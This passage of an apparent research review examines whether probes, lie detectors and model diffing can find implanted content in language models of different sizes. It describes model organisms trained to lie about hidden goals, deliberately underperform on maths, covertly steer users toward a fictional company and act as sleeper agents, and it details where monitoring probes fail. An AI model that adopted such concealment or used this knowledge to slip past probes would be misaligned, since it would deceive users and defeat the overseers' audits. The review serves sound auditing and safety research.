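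Wu and Wei also tested whether small models could be used to predict the results for large ones. They fitted the first law to only the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors at 32 and 72 billion to within 0.02 in 68% of cases. Assuming that the errors stayed the same after 3 billion was as accurate in 23% of cases. This is better evidence for a real trend than a close fit to the data used to derive the law, although it covers a single model family.

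These laws come from base models, but model organisms are usually chat models, so Wu and Wei also trained last-token probes for truth on the chat versions of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labels, the error was 13% to 40% lower in the chat model than in the base model at every size, and the slope was similar (α was 0.30 for chat models and 0.27 for base models). The advantage of larger models evidently survives ordinary chat training. Chat training also lowered the error in two OLMo-3 models, where nearly all of the gain at a million labels had appeared by the end of the first stage, supervised fine-tuning.

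The first step of the cleaner-representation argument concerns linear representation, so it matters whether a more complex probe would find much more than a linear one. Wu and Wei tested this in 13 base models by replacing the linear last-token probe with a small neural network. With a million labels, the AUROC changed by −0.001 on average, so a linear probe could recover almost all the information about truth at that layer and token.

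### Evaluation awareness and temporary facts

Other concepts have produced less regular results. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability grows with model size as a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers found a direction in each layer by subtracting the average activation on deployment-style prompts from the average on test-style prompts. They measured how well each direction separated the two kinds of prompt in a different dataset.

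Three choices in the analysis give reason to doubt that power law. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, and attributed this to possible exposure to evaluation data during training. They also scored each direction by how far its AUROC was from 0.5, so a direction that ranks most prompts backwards, with an AUROC of 0.2, scores the same as one with 0.8. Such a reversal can happen when a direction means something different in the second dataset, as the opposite truth directions in Llama-2-13B illustrate. Finally, they reported the best layer for each model, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

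*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* contradicts the power law. Across 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families, the trend within a family could change direction or even run opposite to the predicted one. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer where a probe best detected evaluation awareness was late in the smaller models and early in the larger ones.

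Because of this movement, an auditor who always reads the same relative depth could conclude that a concept fades as models grow when it has only moved to another layer. By contrast, Wu and Wei found that the best layer for truth in the same Qwen2.5 family was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at every size. Nobody knows whether an implanted fact would stay in place like truth or move like evaluation awareness, so a comparison across sizes should search all the layers and choose the best one using data separate from the data used for the final score.

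The evaluation-awareness results are also noisier than those of Wu and Wei. The study that reported a power law used 203 examples to find its directions and 400 prompts to test them. If the test prompts divide evenly between the two classes, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03. Samples this small could explain some of the ups and downs between neighbouring model sizes, but they would not explain a best layer that moves steadily in one direction.

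Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied facts that exist only in the prompt. Their prompts assigned tasks to several entities, added distracting text and then asked for one entity's task. They used a probe on a middle layer to try to read the right answer. The models came from the Pythia family, which vary in size but were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain the results.

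With six assignments in the prompt, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.167. Probes on the models with 160 and 410 million parameters ended training at or barely above that level. At 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, probe accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.71. Models seem to start holding these assignments in a form that probes can read somewhere below 1 billion parameters, and to change little in this respect from there up to 6.9 billion.

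This is some evidence that the benefits of size can run out, but measuring at a fixed middle layer would miss an improvement elsewhere in the larger model. The content also differs from an implant, since the model has to retain it for the length of a prompt instead of storing it in its weights. In a second family, OLMo-2, the final accuracy was 2.33 times chance at 1 billion parameters and 1.58 times chance at 13 billion, but Ravulapalli and Chadha did not have the code that produced those figures and could not check them.

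Their results also show that a probe can read content that doesn't appear in a model's answers. In one set of 400 trials, the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model gave 272 wrong answers, and the probe identified the right answer in 225 of them. If larger models hold implanted content in a more readable form, an auditor with a probe could find it more easily even when the model rarely expresses it. In a separate test on the model's errors, though, a decoder trained on the model's output scores did about as well as one trained on its final activations, so some of what a probe finds may be available without looking inside the model.

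### Deception becomes easier to read and more spread out

As models grow, a concept can become easier to read while spreading over more directions. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern for deception. The researchers used four Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two versions, with 1.5 and 7 billion, that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers then trained a probe on the model's activation at the last token to distinguish the two kinds of argument.

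The probes performed at chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter models, but reached 70% to 80% accuracy on the larger Qwen models and over 90% on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Boxo and colleagues then counted directions using iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, removes its direction from every activation and trains another on what is left, repeating until accuracy falls to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 in both the 14-billion Qwen model and the 7-billion DeepSeek model.

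The two findings are compatible because a probe can add up many weak signals. Suppose deception shifts a small model's activations by 0.3σ along each of 20 independent directions, and a large model's by 0.2σ along each of 100. A probe that combines all the directions separates deceptive from non-deceptive activations by 0.3√20, or 1.3σ, in the small model and 0.2√100, or 2σ, in the large one. Its AUROC is therefore higher in the large model (0.92 versus 0.83), even though the AUROC for any single direction is lower (0.56 versus 0.58).

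If implanted content behaves like this, it would be easier to find in larger models with a trained probe, but slightly harder to find by reading through a list of separate features. An auditor using a sparse autoencoder might find a hundred features loosely related to cakes, but none that clearly represents the false temperature.

Greater width alone could explain the extra directions only if their number rose more than proportionally with width. Qwen2.5's activations are 2,048 numbers wide at 3 billion parameters, 3,584 at 7 billion and 5,120 at 14 billion. The 3-billion-parameter model has 20 directions, so proportional growth would give 35 at 7 billion and 50 at 14 billion. The reported number is nearly 100 in both.

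But the number of rounds can far exceed the number of directions that encode the concept. A probe trained on limited data finds the right direction only approximately, so removing that direction leaves part of the signal behind. If c is the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the true one, each round leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the signal. Reducing the signal along a single direction to a tenth therefore takes about 49 rounds when c = 0.3 and about 113 when c = 0.2.

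Width affects this error too, because a probe has more weights to estimate in a wider model. If the noise is equal in all dimensions, and the signal strength and number of examples stay the same, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to width. That would again raise the number from 20 to at most 50 in the 14-billion-parameter model. The rest of the increase may come from the stronger signal in the larger models, since a probe that starts at 90% accuracy has to lose more accuracy before it reaches chance. It may also reflect a real spread over more directions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

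The models' texts also differed. An evaluator classified 66.5% of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, but larger models may still have given the probe clearer examples. Having every model read the same arguments would remove this difference. The researchers also acknowledge that writing a wrong argument on request may not be deception in the usual sense.

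### Whether width makes any labels easier to separate

Probes may do better on larger models only because wider activations make any set of labels easier to separate. A linear probe on activations of width d can fit any labels on d + 1 examples, provided the examples are affinely independent. That is 3,585 examples for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 8,193 for the 72-billion-parameter one. A last-token probe could therefore perfectly separate 1,000 randomly labelled statements in either model.

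Testing on new examples removes this advantage. Random labels have no pattern that carries over to other statements, so a probe that has memorised them scores an AUROC of about 0.5 on new ones, whatever the width. Wu and Wei's results all come from separate test examples. For truth, they also used different relations for training and testing, so a probe might be trained on statements about birthplaces and tested on statements about marriages.

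The all-layer probe needed 8,200 labels to get halfway to its floor on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 on the largest, although it had 21,504 weights on the smallest and 655,360 on the largest. If the larger models' extra dimensions simply gave the probe more room to memorise, it should have needed more labels on the largest model, because it had more weights to estimate.

A probe can memorise which words go with which label, and a separate test set won't catch this if the same words occur in training and testing. Control tasks address this by giving each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe that does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one may be relying on the identity of the words. The useful measure is therefore the difference between the two accuracies, which should grow with model size if larger models represent concepts more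 separably.

Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, but their twin examples provide some of the same protection. "United States Marine Corps" is the right answer for some people and the wrong one for others, so a probe gains little from recognising the phrase. The protection is incomplete, since a classifier given only the text of a single statement reaches an AUROC of 0.85 for given names and 0.61 for one other relation in the truth test set. A given name, for example, often appears in the person's full name. A control task at every model size would show whether larger models make such shortcuts easier to use.

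Even after controlling for words, a wider network may separate true from false statements better because it computes more combinations of its input, some of which may happen to line up with truth even if the model has learned nothing about it. Wu and Wei tested this by holding width fixed and varying training, using saved copies of OLMo-3 from different points in pretraining. With the last-token probe and a million labels, the truth error in the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released version, so learning clearly contributes a great deal that width does not. The 32-billion model still had an error of 0.177 after 15,000 steps, which means a large model early in training was harder to read than a smaller one that had finished.

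The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models can be compared at equal width, because both have activations 5,120 numbers wide. In all six tasks, the all-layer probe needed fewer labels on the larger model to reach an error of 0.10. The number fell from 17,000 to 9,900 for truth and from 96,000 to 29,000 for jailbreaks. Width can't explain the improvement, but the extra layers might, since this probe read 64 layers in the larger model and 48 in the smaller one. The last-token probe, which reads one layer, needed about the same number of labels in both models (65 and 63) to get halfway to its error floor on truth.

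Across all five families, width and parameter count predict probe error about equally well, since the two usually grow together. For truth alone, width predicts error slightly better. These data rule out memorisation as the main explanation, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from width. If width is the main cause, the gains may slow in models above about 70 billion parameters, which have grown mostly by adding layers.

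### Probes need labels

All of these probes were trained on examples that had been labelled, or at least sorted into two groups. Probes on larger models need far fewer of them. To reach an error of 0.15 on harmful requests, the all-layer probe needed 3,200 labels on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 36 on the 72-billion-parameter one. An auditor who suspects implanted content about oven temperatures could write 36 statements on the topic in an afternoon, but an auditor with no particular suspicion has no labels, so D is zero and the formula gives an error of 0.5 at every model size.

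Methods that use no labels may not avoid this problem. In Marks and Tegmark's plots, which use no labels, true and false statements separate in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but the statements in each set vary in little except truth. In ordinary web text, topic, language and style would vary far more, and truth would be unlikely to appear among the two main directions. Contrast-consistent search, which Marks and Tegmark also tested, learns without labels but needs pairs of statements with opposite truth values. To use it on the cake organism, an auditor would have to write one statement with 450°F and another with 350°F, and so would already have to suspect the oven temperature.

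## Whether fine-tuned content is as readable as what a model learned in pretraining

The scaling laws for probes apply to implanted content only if a model represents that content in much the same way as what it learned in pretraining. Researchers have checked this by training probes on natural examples and applying them to implanted content. The results depend on the kind of content.

### Implanted facts compared with genuine knowledge

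Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and grouped them by plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Next were false versions of earlier events and technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

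The researchers then applied their truth probe to pairs of answers, one matching the implanted fact and one matching the fact it replaced. An implant passed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the real answer as false. Most facts implanted with synthetic documents passed, except the least plausible ones. A probe for natural truths evidently works on these implants too, as the cleaner-representation argument requires.

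But the test is easy to pass, because false facts stated only in the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) also did well, even though the model often gave them up when challenged. Slocum and colleagues therefore looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama 3.1 8B model and added 20 topics without implants. A linear probe learned to distinguish true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and was tested on the remaining one, so it could learn from the other implants what a planted falsehood looks like. The researchers included the true implants so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

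This probe identified most of the implanted false facts as false. It missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. The most plausible implants were therefore as readable as ordinary knowledge, but this also meant the probe could not distinguish them from it. An auditor can use a truth probe to check whether a model accepts a particular claim, but not to find plausible implants among the model's beliefs, whatever the model's size.

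The probe did detect the less plausible implants, but it may have been responding to documents that presented a fact as unusual, rather than to disbelief. When the researchers broke the probe down with a sparse autoencoder, they found features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal or conventional a text is. The synthetic documents also used words like "surprising" more often than web text does.

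The study compared model sizes only on behaviour. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models accepted them as often as smaller ones or more often. Acceptance was already near its maximum on open questions, but it rose with size on multiple-choice questions and on a test that fully describes both the true and the false world. The researchers had developed their method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which may have favoured larger models somewhat. They ran the easy probe test at 70 billion parameters and the strict one at 8 billion, so these results can't show whether implants resemble natural knowledge more closely in larger models.

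### Detecting lies that a prompt asks for

Lying offers a way to compare natural and implanted behaviour, because a model may lie on instruction or because fine-tuning taught it to. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute tested four detectors on both. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. The detectors work as follows:

- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the conversation, including any reasoning the model wrote before answering (its chain of thought), and rates from 0 to 10 how likely a lie is. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
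- The Apollo probe, a method from the safety lab Apollo Research, learns from activations on simple statements that follow either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. It then averages its score over the tokens of an answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe learns from activations at the moment when the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?". Its training examples include lies that the model confesses and lies that it maintains.
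- The unrelated-questions classifier never looks inside the model. It asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation and learns how lying changes the probabilities of the two answers.

For the last three, the researchers set the detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of ordinary chatbot answers. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

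For the prompted lies, 64 system prompts gave models reasons to answer trivia questions falsely, and another 64 encouraged honesty. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, every detector tended to do better on more capable models. The Spearman correlation between a model's capability and a detector's performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely.

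These correlations are with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a score for general capability, not with parameter count. The table shows how much this difference matters, using published balanced accuracy on prompted lies for individual models from three families.

| Model | Capability index | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions | Chain-of-thought judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
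| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Within each family, both probes did better on the largest model than on the smallest, which agrees with the scaling laws for truth probes. But both did worse on Qwen3-32B than on Qwen3-14B, and both did better on the newer Qwen3.5-4B than on Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters. On Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters and the highest index, the Apollo probe scored only 0.84 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.73. Better training seems to make lies easier to read at least as reliably as greater size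 does. The judge's trend also depends on whether a model writes out separate reasoning for the judge to read. The Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 models don't, and the judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on them.

### The same detectors on trained lies

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms on two models of the same size, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Four of the behaviours, including inventing citations in answers about AI safety, came from AuditBench. Others assumed that every user was a woman, or that every user was a man, and one deliberately gave wrong answers to maths questions in English. All of the organisms denied their behaviour when asked.

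To make an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and the denial, then collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another language model made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then removed the system prompt and trained the model on the corrected answers. Because this form of transcript distillation trains the model on its own prompted behaviour, one might expect the trained lies to closely resemble prompted ones.

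The three detectors that don't read the reasoning nevertheless did much worse. The table shows their median scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

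The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time, even though its balanced accuracy was close to chance. If the scores follow normal distributions, the gap between the mean scores for lies and honest answers halved, from 1.9 standard deviations to 0.95. At that gap, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers catches only about 8% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Much of the apparent collapse may therefore come from the strict threshold.

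It is also unclear how much of the loss came from fine-tuning, because lying about a hidden habit differs from lying about trivia. To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender behaviour without fine-tuning it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still performed at chance (0.50 and 0.51). These detectors don't carry over from trivia to this kind of lie, so at least for this behaviour, their failure doesn't show that fine-tuned content is harder to read.

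The Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 when the behaviour was prompted and about 0.83 on organisms trained to show the same behaviour. The gap between lies and honest answers fell from roughly 1.9 standard deviations to 1.35. This is the closest comparison available between the same content in a prompt and in the weights, and it suggests that the probe lost nearly a third of its signal when the content was moved into the weights.

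### Whether the organisms believe what they deny

Low scores on trained lies could also mean that some of the organisms aren't lying. Suppose a model is fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. If it still believes the sky is blue, it is lying. But it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex, with nothing inside it that marks the statement as false. In the last two cases, the researchers have mislabeled the statement as a lie, and a lie detector is correct not to flag it.

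Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For several families, including AuditBench, their makers had checked only that the behaviour appeared. Many of these organisms run on Llama 3.3 70B, whose statements about itself are unreliable even without implanted content. When asked about four AuditBench behaviours it had never learned, it said it had them in 17.5% to 20% of cases, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

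The researchers checked their own organisms' beliefs in two ways. They discarded any training example whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Since training on such reasoning could teach a model to recite it, they also tested some of the organisms in new situations where the belief matters but nobody asks about it. In one test, the organisms had to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The organisms based on Qwen 3.6 used the trained gender in 78% of such cases and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

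This verification explains much of the success of the chain-of-thought judge, whose median balanced accuracy on the trained lies was 0.82, far above that of the other detectors. The researchers built the organisms from examples whose reasoning states the hidden belief, so a judge that reads the reasoning would almost certainly find it. The judge would lose this advantage on an organism whose written reasoning leaves out the belief.

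Verifying that an organism is lying is circular, because researchers must first detect its real belief, which already amounts to lie detection. Every verified testbed therefore leaves out organisms whose beliefs nobody can detect, and these are the hardest to audit. Unverified testbeds count reflexes as lies, which makes detectors look worse than they are.

### Better probes recover much of the signal

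*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied both prompted and trained deception. The researchers prompted deception by using a system prompt to give AI agents a hidden task alongside the user's, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger's account. To study trained deception, they used eight model organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B, seven of them from *Did you lie?*.

They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In nearly all of the false examples, the assistant contradicts a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the conversation, so the label doesn't depend on any hidden belief. The most elaborate probe, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers at every token of the last exchange. It was not trained on any of the organisms' own lies.

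To test the probes, the researchers asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. The visible denials looked alike, but only denials of its own goal were lies. With the reasoning removed and the question "Did you respond truthfully?" added, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.91. It scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths organism. A set of linear probes averaged over layers had a median of 0.90, so these lies are mostly readable with linear probes.

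In a comparison closer to the earlier experiment, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven shared organisms, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute between 0.09 and 0.21 of the 0.19 difference to the probe's design, depending on which single-layer probe they compare it with. The rest comes from differences such as the training data and the choice of honest answers. This comparison left the organisms' reasoning in place, so the larger probe may have picked up some of what the reasoning stated. Even so, the weak June 2026 results were clearly due in part to the probes rather than the implants.

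Looking inside the model gave little advantage in this test. The researchers compared the probabilities that the organism gave to "No" and "Yes" after the same question about truthfulness. This measure also had a median AUROC of 0.91. With a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, the axial probe detected a median of 40% of the lies, compared with 39% for the organism's answer probabilities.

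### Implants that are readable only in context

The maths organism had easily passed belief verification, since it reasoned about underperforming on nearly every new maths question. Yet when someone asked whether it underperforms, the probe could hardly distinguish its denials from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues then added an example in the preceding turn, where the organism answered a maths question in its usual way. This raised the AUROC to 0.93, and the same change raised it at least slightly for all eight organisms. The implant was in the weights with or without the example, but without it the model apparently didn't represent itself as having the habit when it denied it.

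The researchers built the eighth organism to show this dependence on context. It steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only if the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. For enterprise customers, the axial probe detected false denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt said "free" instead of "enterprise", the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that with the "free" prompt, the organism takes on a persona with no hidden goal, so its denial may not be a lie.

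An auditor who asks general questions about hidden goals could therefore miss the Bird Labs organism, whatever the model's size. Trying another system prompt might help, but training a probe on more labels wouldn't.

All eight organisms have 27 billion parameters, so they provide no evidence about size. On prompted side tasks, nearly every probe improved as the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models grew, and all did much worse on the smallest model in each family. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on false statements that models from Chinese developers made about politically sensitive topics. No one prompted these statements or implanted them for a test, so they are closer to what an auditor would meet in practice. With a follow-up question, the probes' AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 at 2 billion parameters and at least 0.98 from 9 billion up.

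This is the most encouraging result for the view that content from later training is more readable in larger models, but it has weaknesses. The researchers used only answers that an outside judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The judge could distinguish the two groups from the text, so the probes may also have used differences in wording. The entire gain came between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and there was almost no room for improvement after that. It is also unclear whether the models learned these statements in pretraining or afterwards.

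### Fine-tuning that reuses existing directions

Implanted content would most directly inherit the readability of natural concepts if fine-tuning strengthened something the model already represents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reviews earlier research that mostly supports this view of fine-tuning, finding that it adjusts existing capabilities more than it creates new ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2024 that simple probes could catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Their probes, like the later Did-You-Lie probe, used follow-up questions, so they relied on the model already having a general representation of its own misconduct.

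The most detailed evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations reflected only the described speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions in each of four subject areas, including computer code and sports. The directions for different subjects had an overlap score of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected for random directions.

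Fine-tuning appears to work through these directions. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's graded answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the directions from the activations throughout training, none were. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers, with no training. Organisms trained separately on different subjects also shared a common direction.

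An auditor could in principle use the reference model to prepare a probe for such an implant before seeing the organism. But the probe would show only that the organism had taken on a reckless character, not whether it had learned this from medical advice or from code. The experiment also covers only one model, which had already been through chat training, so the directions may not come from pretraining. Removing them also prevented the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so they may represent more than a general persona.

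*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found some reuse in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It traced misalignment in three separate fine-tunes of the model to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Three of the five most important heads were in the same places in all three fine-tunes, although heads in the same place don't necessarily have the same function.

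Reuse might weaken as models grow. One explanation of emergent misalignment, reviewed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, is that strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it, including harmful ones. If overlaps shrink in wider models, training on bad medical advice would strengthen a general persona less, and an auditor would have a weaker general signal to look for. Nadaf's account, in which the model already uses one persona representation across many subjects, doesn't imply that reuse weakens with size. Comparing the two accounts would require model organisms of several sizes.

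Fine-tuning can also create new features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a small network can learn a feature absent from pretraining while keeping its old features intact, and that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the dimension d. The proof covers far simpler networks than language models, but it shows that fine-tuning does not have to reuse existing features. There is no reason to expect a probe trained on natural concepts to detect such a new feature.

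### Which implants inherit the readability of natural concepts

Whether an implant is as readable as pretrained content seems to depend on whether training leads the model to use a representation it already has. Slocum and colleagues could predict how well a false fact would implant from its plausibility, measured as the probability the original model gave to the false answer. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures. The way the training data presents the fact also matters. In one experiment, they trained on conversations with a system prompt that called the facts false and told the model to pretend otherwise, and the model no longer accepted the facts once they removed the prompt. They suspect that training had changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary beliefs.

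Plausible facts implanted through documents are therefore the most likely to follow the scaling laws for truth. An auditor who suspects a specific implanted fact should find it easier to confirm in a larger model, although a truth probe will not show that the fact was implanted. A broad change of character, as in emergent misalignment, also appears to use a representation the model already had. A general probe can flag this kind of implant without labels for the particular content.

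Hidden goals are only partly readable through what the model learned in pretraining. The general representation of saying something false helps reveal them, but only in contexts where the model represents the goal as its own. Implanted facts that contradict basic knowledge are represented less like natural truths, and the style of the training documents may be what distinguishes them. There is no particular reason to expect that difference to become clearer with model size as quickly as truth does. The cake organism's implanted fact, a baking temperature of 450°F, is hard to classify because it contradicts many recipes but no law of nature.

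If a model learns a reflex without an underlying belief, a truth probe or lie detector has nothing to detect, however large the model is. An auditor would have to find the reflex by observing the model's behaviour or by comparing the organism with its reference model.

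## Implanted content examined at several model sizes

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* is the largest test of model diffing, which compares an organism with its reference model. It also offers the most direct comparison of model sizes, covering 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Implanted content | Models | Organisms |
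|---|---|---|
| Five false facts, from synthetic documents | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 32B | 20 |
| Bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 6 |
| A secret word in a guessing game | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B | 6 |
| A love of cats, from training on lists of numbers | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |

The paper sometimes calls the Llama model with the false facts "Llama 3.2 8B". This must be a mistake for the 1-billion-parameter model, because the model is listed as 1B in the captions and appendices, and Meta never released an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

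Minder and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activation differences over 10,000 web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens, which gave five vectors per organism.

The researchers translated these vectors into words mainly with a method called Patchscope. They gave the organism a prompt in which several words each appeared twice, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. They then replaced the activation at the question mark with one of the five vectors, and the organism tended to continue the pattern with a word for whatever the vector represented. They kept only words that came up with three different prompts. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the implanted content, depending on the model and the type of implant.

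The researchers also used the vectors for steering, adding a vector to the activations at every token while the organism writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one of 20 test requests, the steered cake organism wrote about a cake baking method.

Both methods first rescale the vector to the typical length of the model's activations, then search for the strength that works best. Neither therefore depends directly on the implant's share of the activation, which dilution would reduce. A smaller share could still let noise change the vector's direction, but averaging removes most of the noise. If the differences varied from text to text by 20 times the length of the implant's shift, averaging 10,000 texts would reduce that noise to a fifth of the shift, and the resulting vector would have a cosine of 0.98 with the true direction. If a larger model diluted the shift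 fourfold, the cosine would still be 0.78.

An automated auditor based on GPT-5 was given the translated words, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. It could also send five prompts to both the organism and the reference model. It found at least the broad objective (a grade of at least 2 out of 5) for 91% of the organisms and received a grade of 4 or more for 30%. The best auditor without activation differences could send 50 prompts, but it found the broad objective for only 39% and almost never received a 4. Even with no prompts, the first auditor found the broad objective for 82%.

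The auditor's ability made little difference. GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model, found the broad objective for 97% of organisms in a single run. But Patchscope and steering use the organism itself to turn vectors into text, so a larger organism might produce clearer text even if its vectors are no clearer.

### Qwen3 with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters

Only two of the seven models, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 32B, come from the same family and have the same implants. These are five false facts about cake baking, a Kansas vote on abortion, a habit of programmers, the approval of a drug and Roman concrete. The standard dose was 40,000 documents per fact.

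Minder and colleagues fitted a regression to the auditors' grades to estimate the effect of each model while accounting for the type of implant, the auditor, the grader, the number of prompts and access to activation differences. Access to activation differences had the largest positive effect. The estimates for most models, including both Qwen3 models, were compatible with no effect. Only Gemma 2 9B credibly differed, with modestly lower grades.

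A nineteenfold increase in size therefore made the false facts neither clearly harder nor clearly easier to find. This is evidence against their becoming much harder to find, but five facts per model are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.8 across facts, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/5), or about 0.5. A gap of less than one grade could therefore easily go undetected, where one grade is the difference between naming the topic and naming one of the false claims. Comparing the two models fact by fact would reduce this uncertainty somewhat.

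The other models add little to the size comparison. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models share no type of implant with the other five, so a difference in grades could come from either the model or the kind of content. Gemma 2 9B's lower grades are weak evidence for dilution because they come from three guessing-game organisms, and the only comparable organisms are on Qwen3 1.7B, which belongs to another family.

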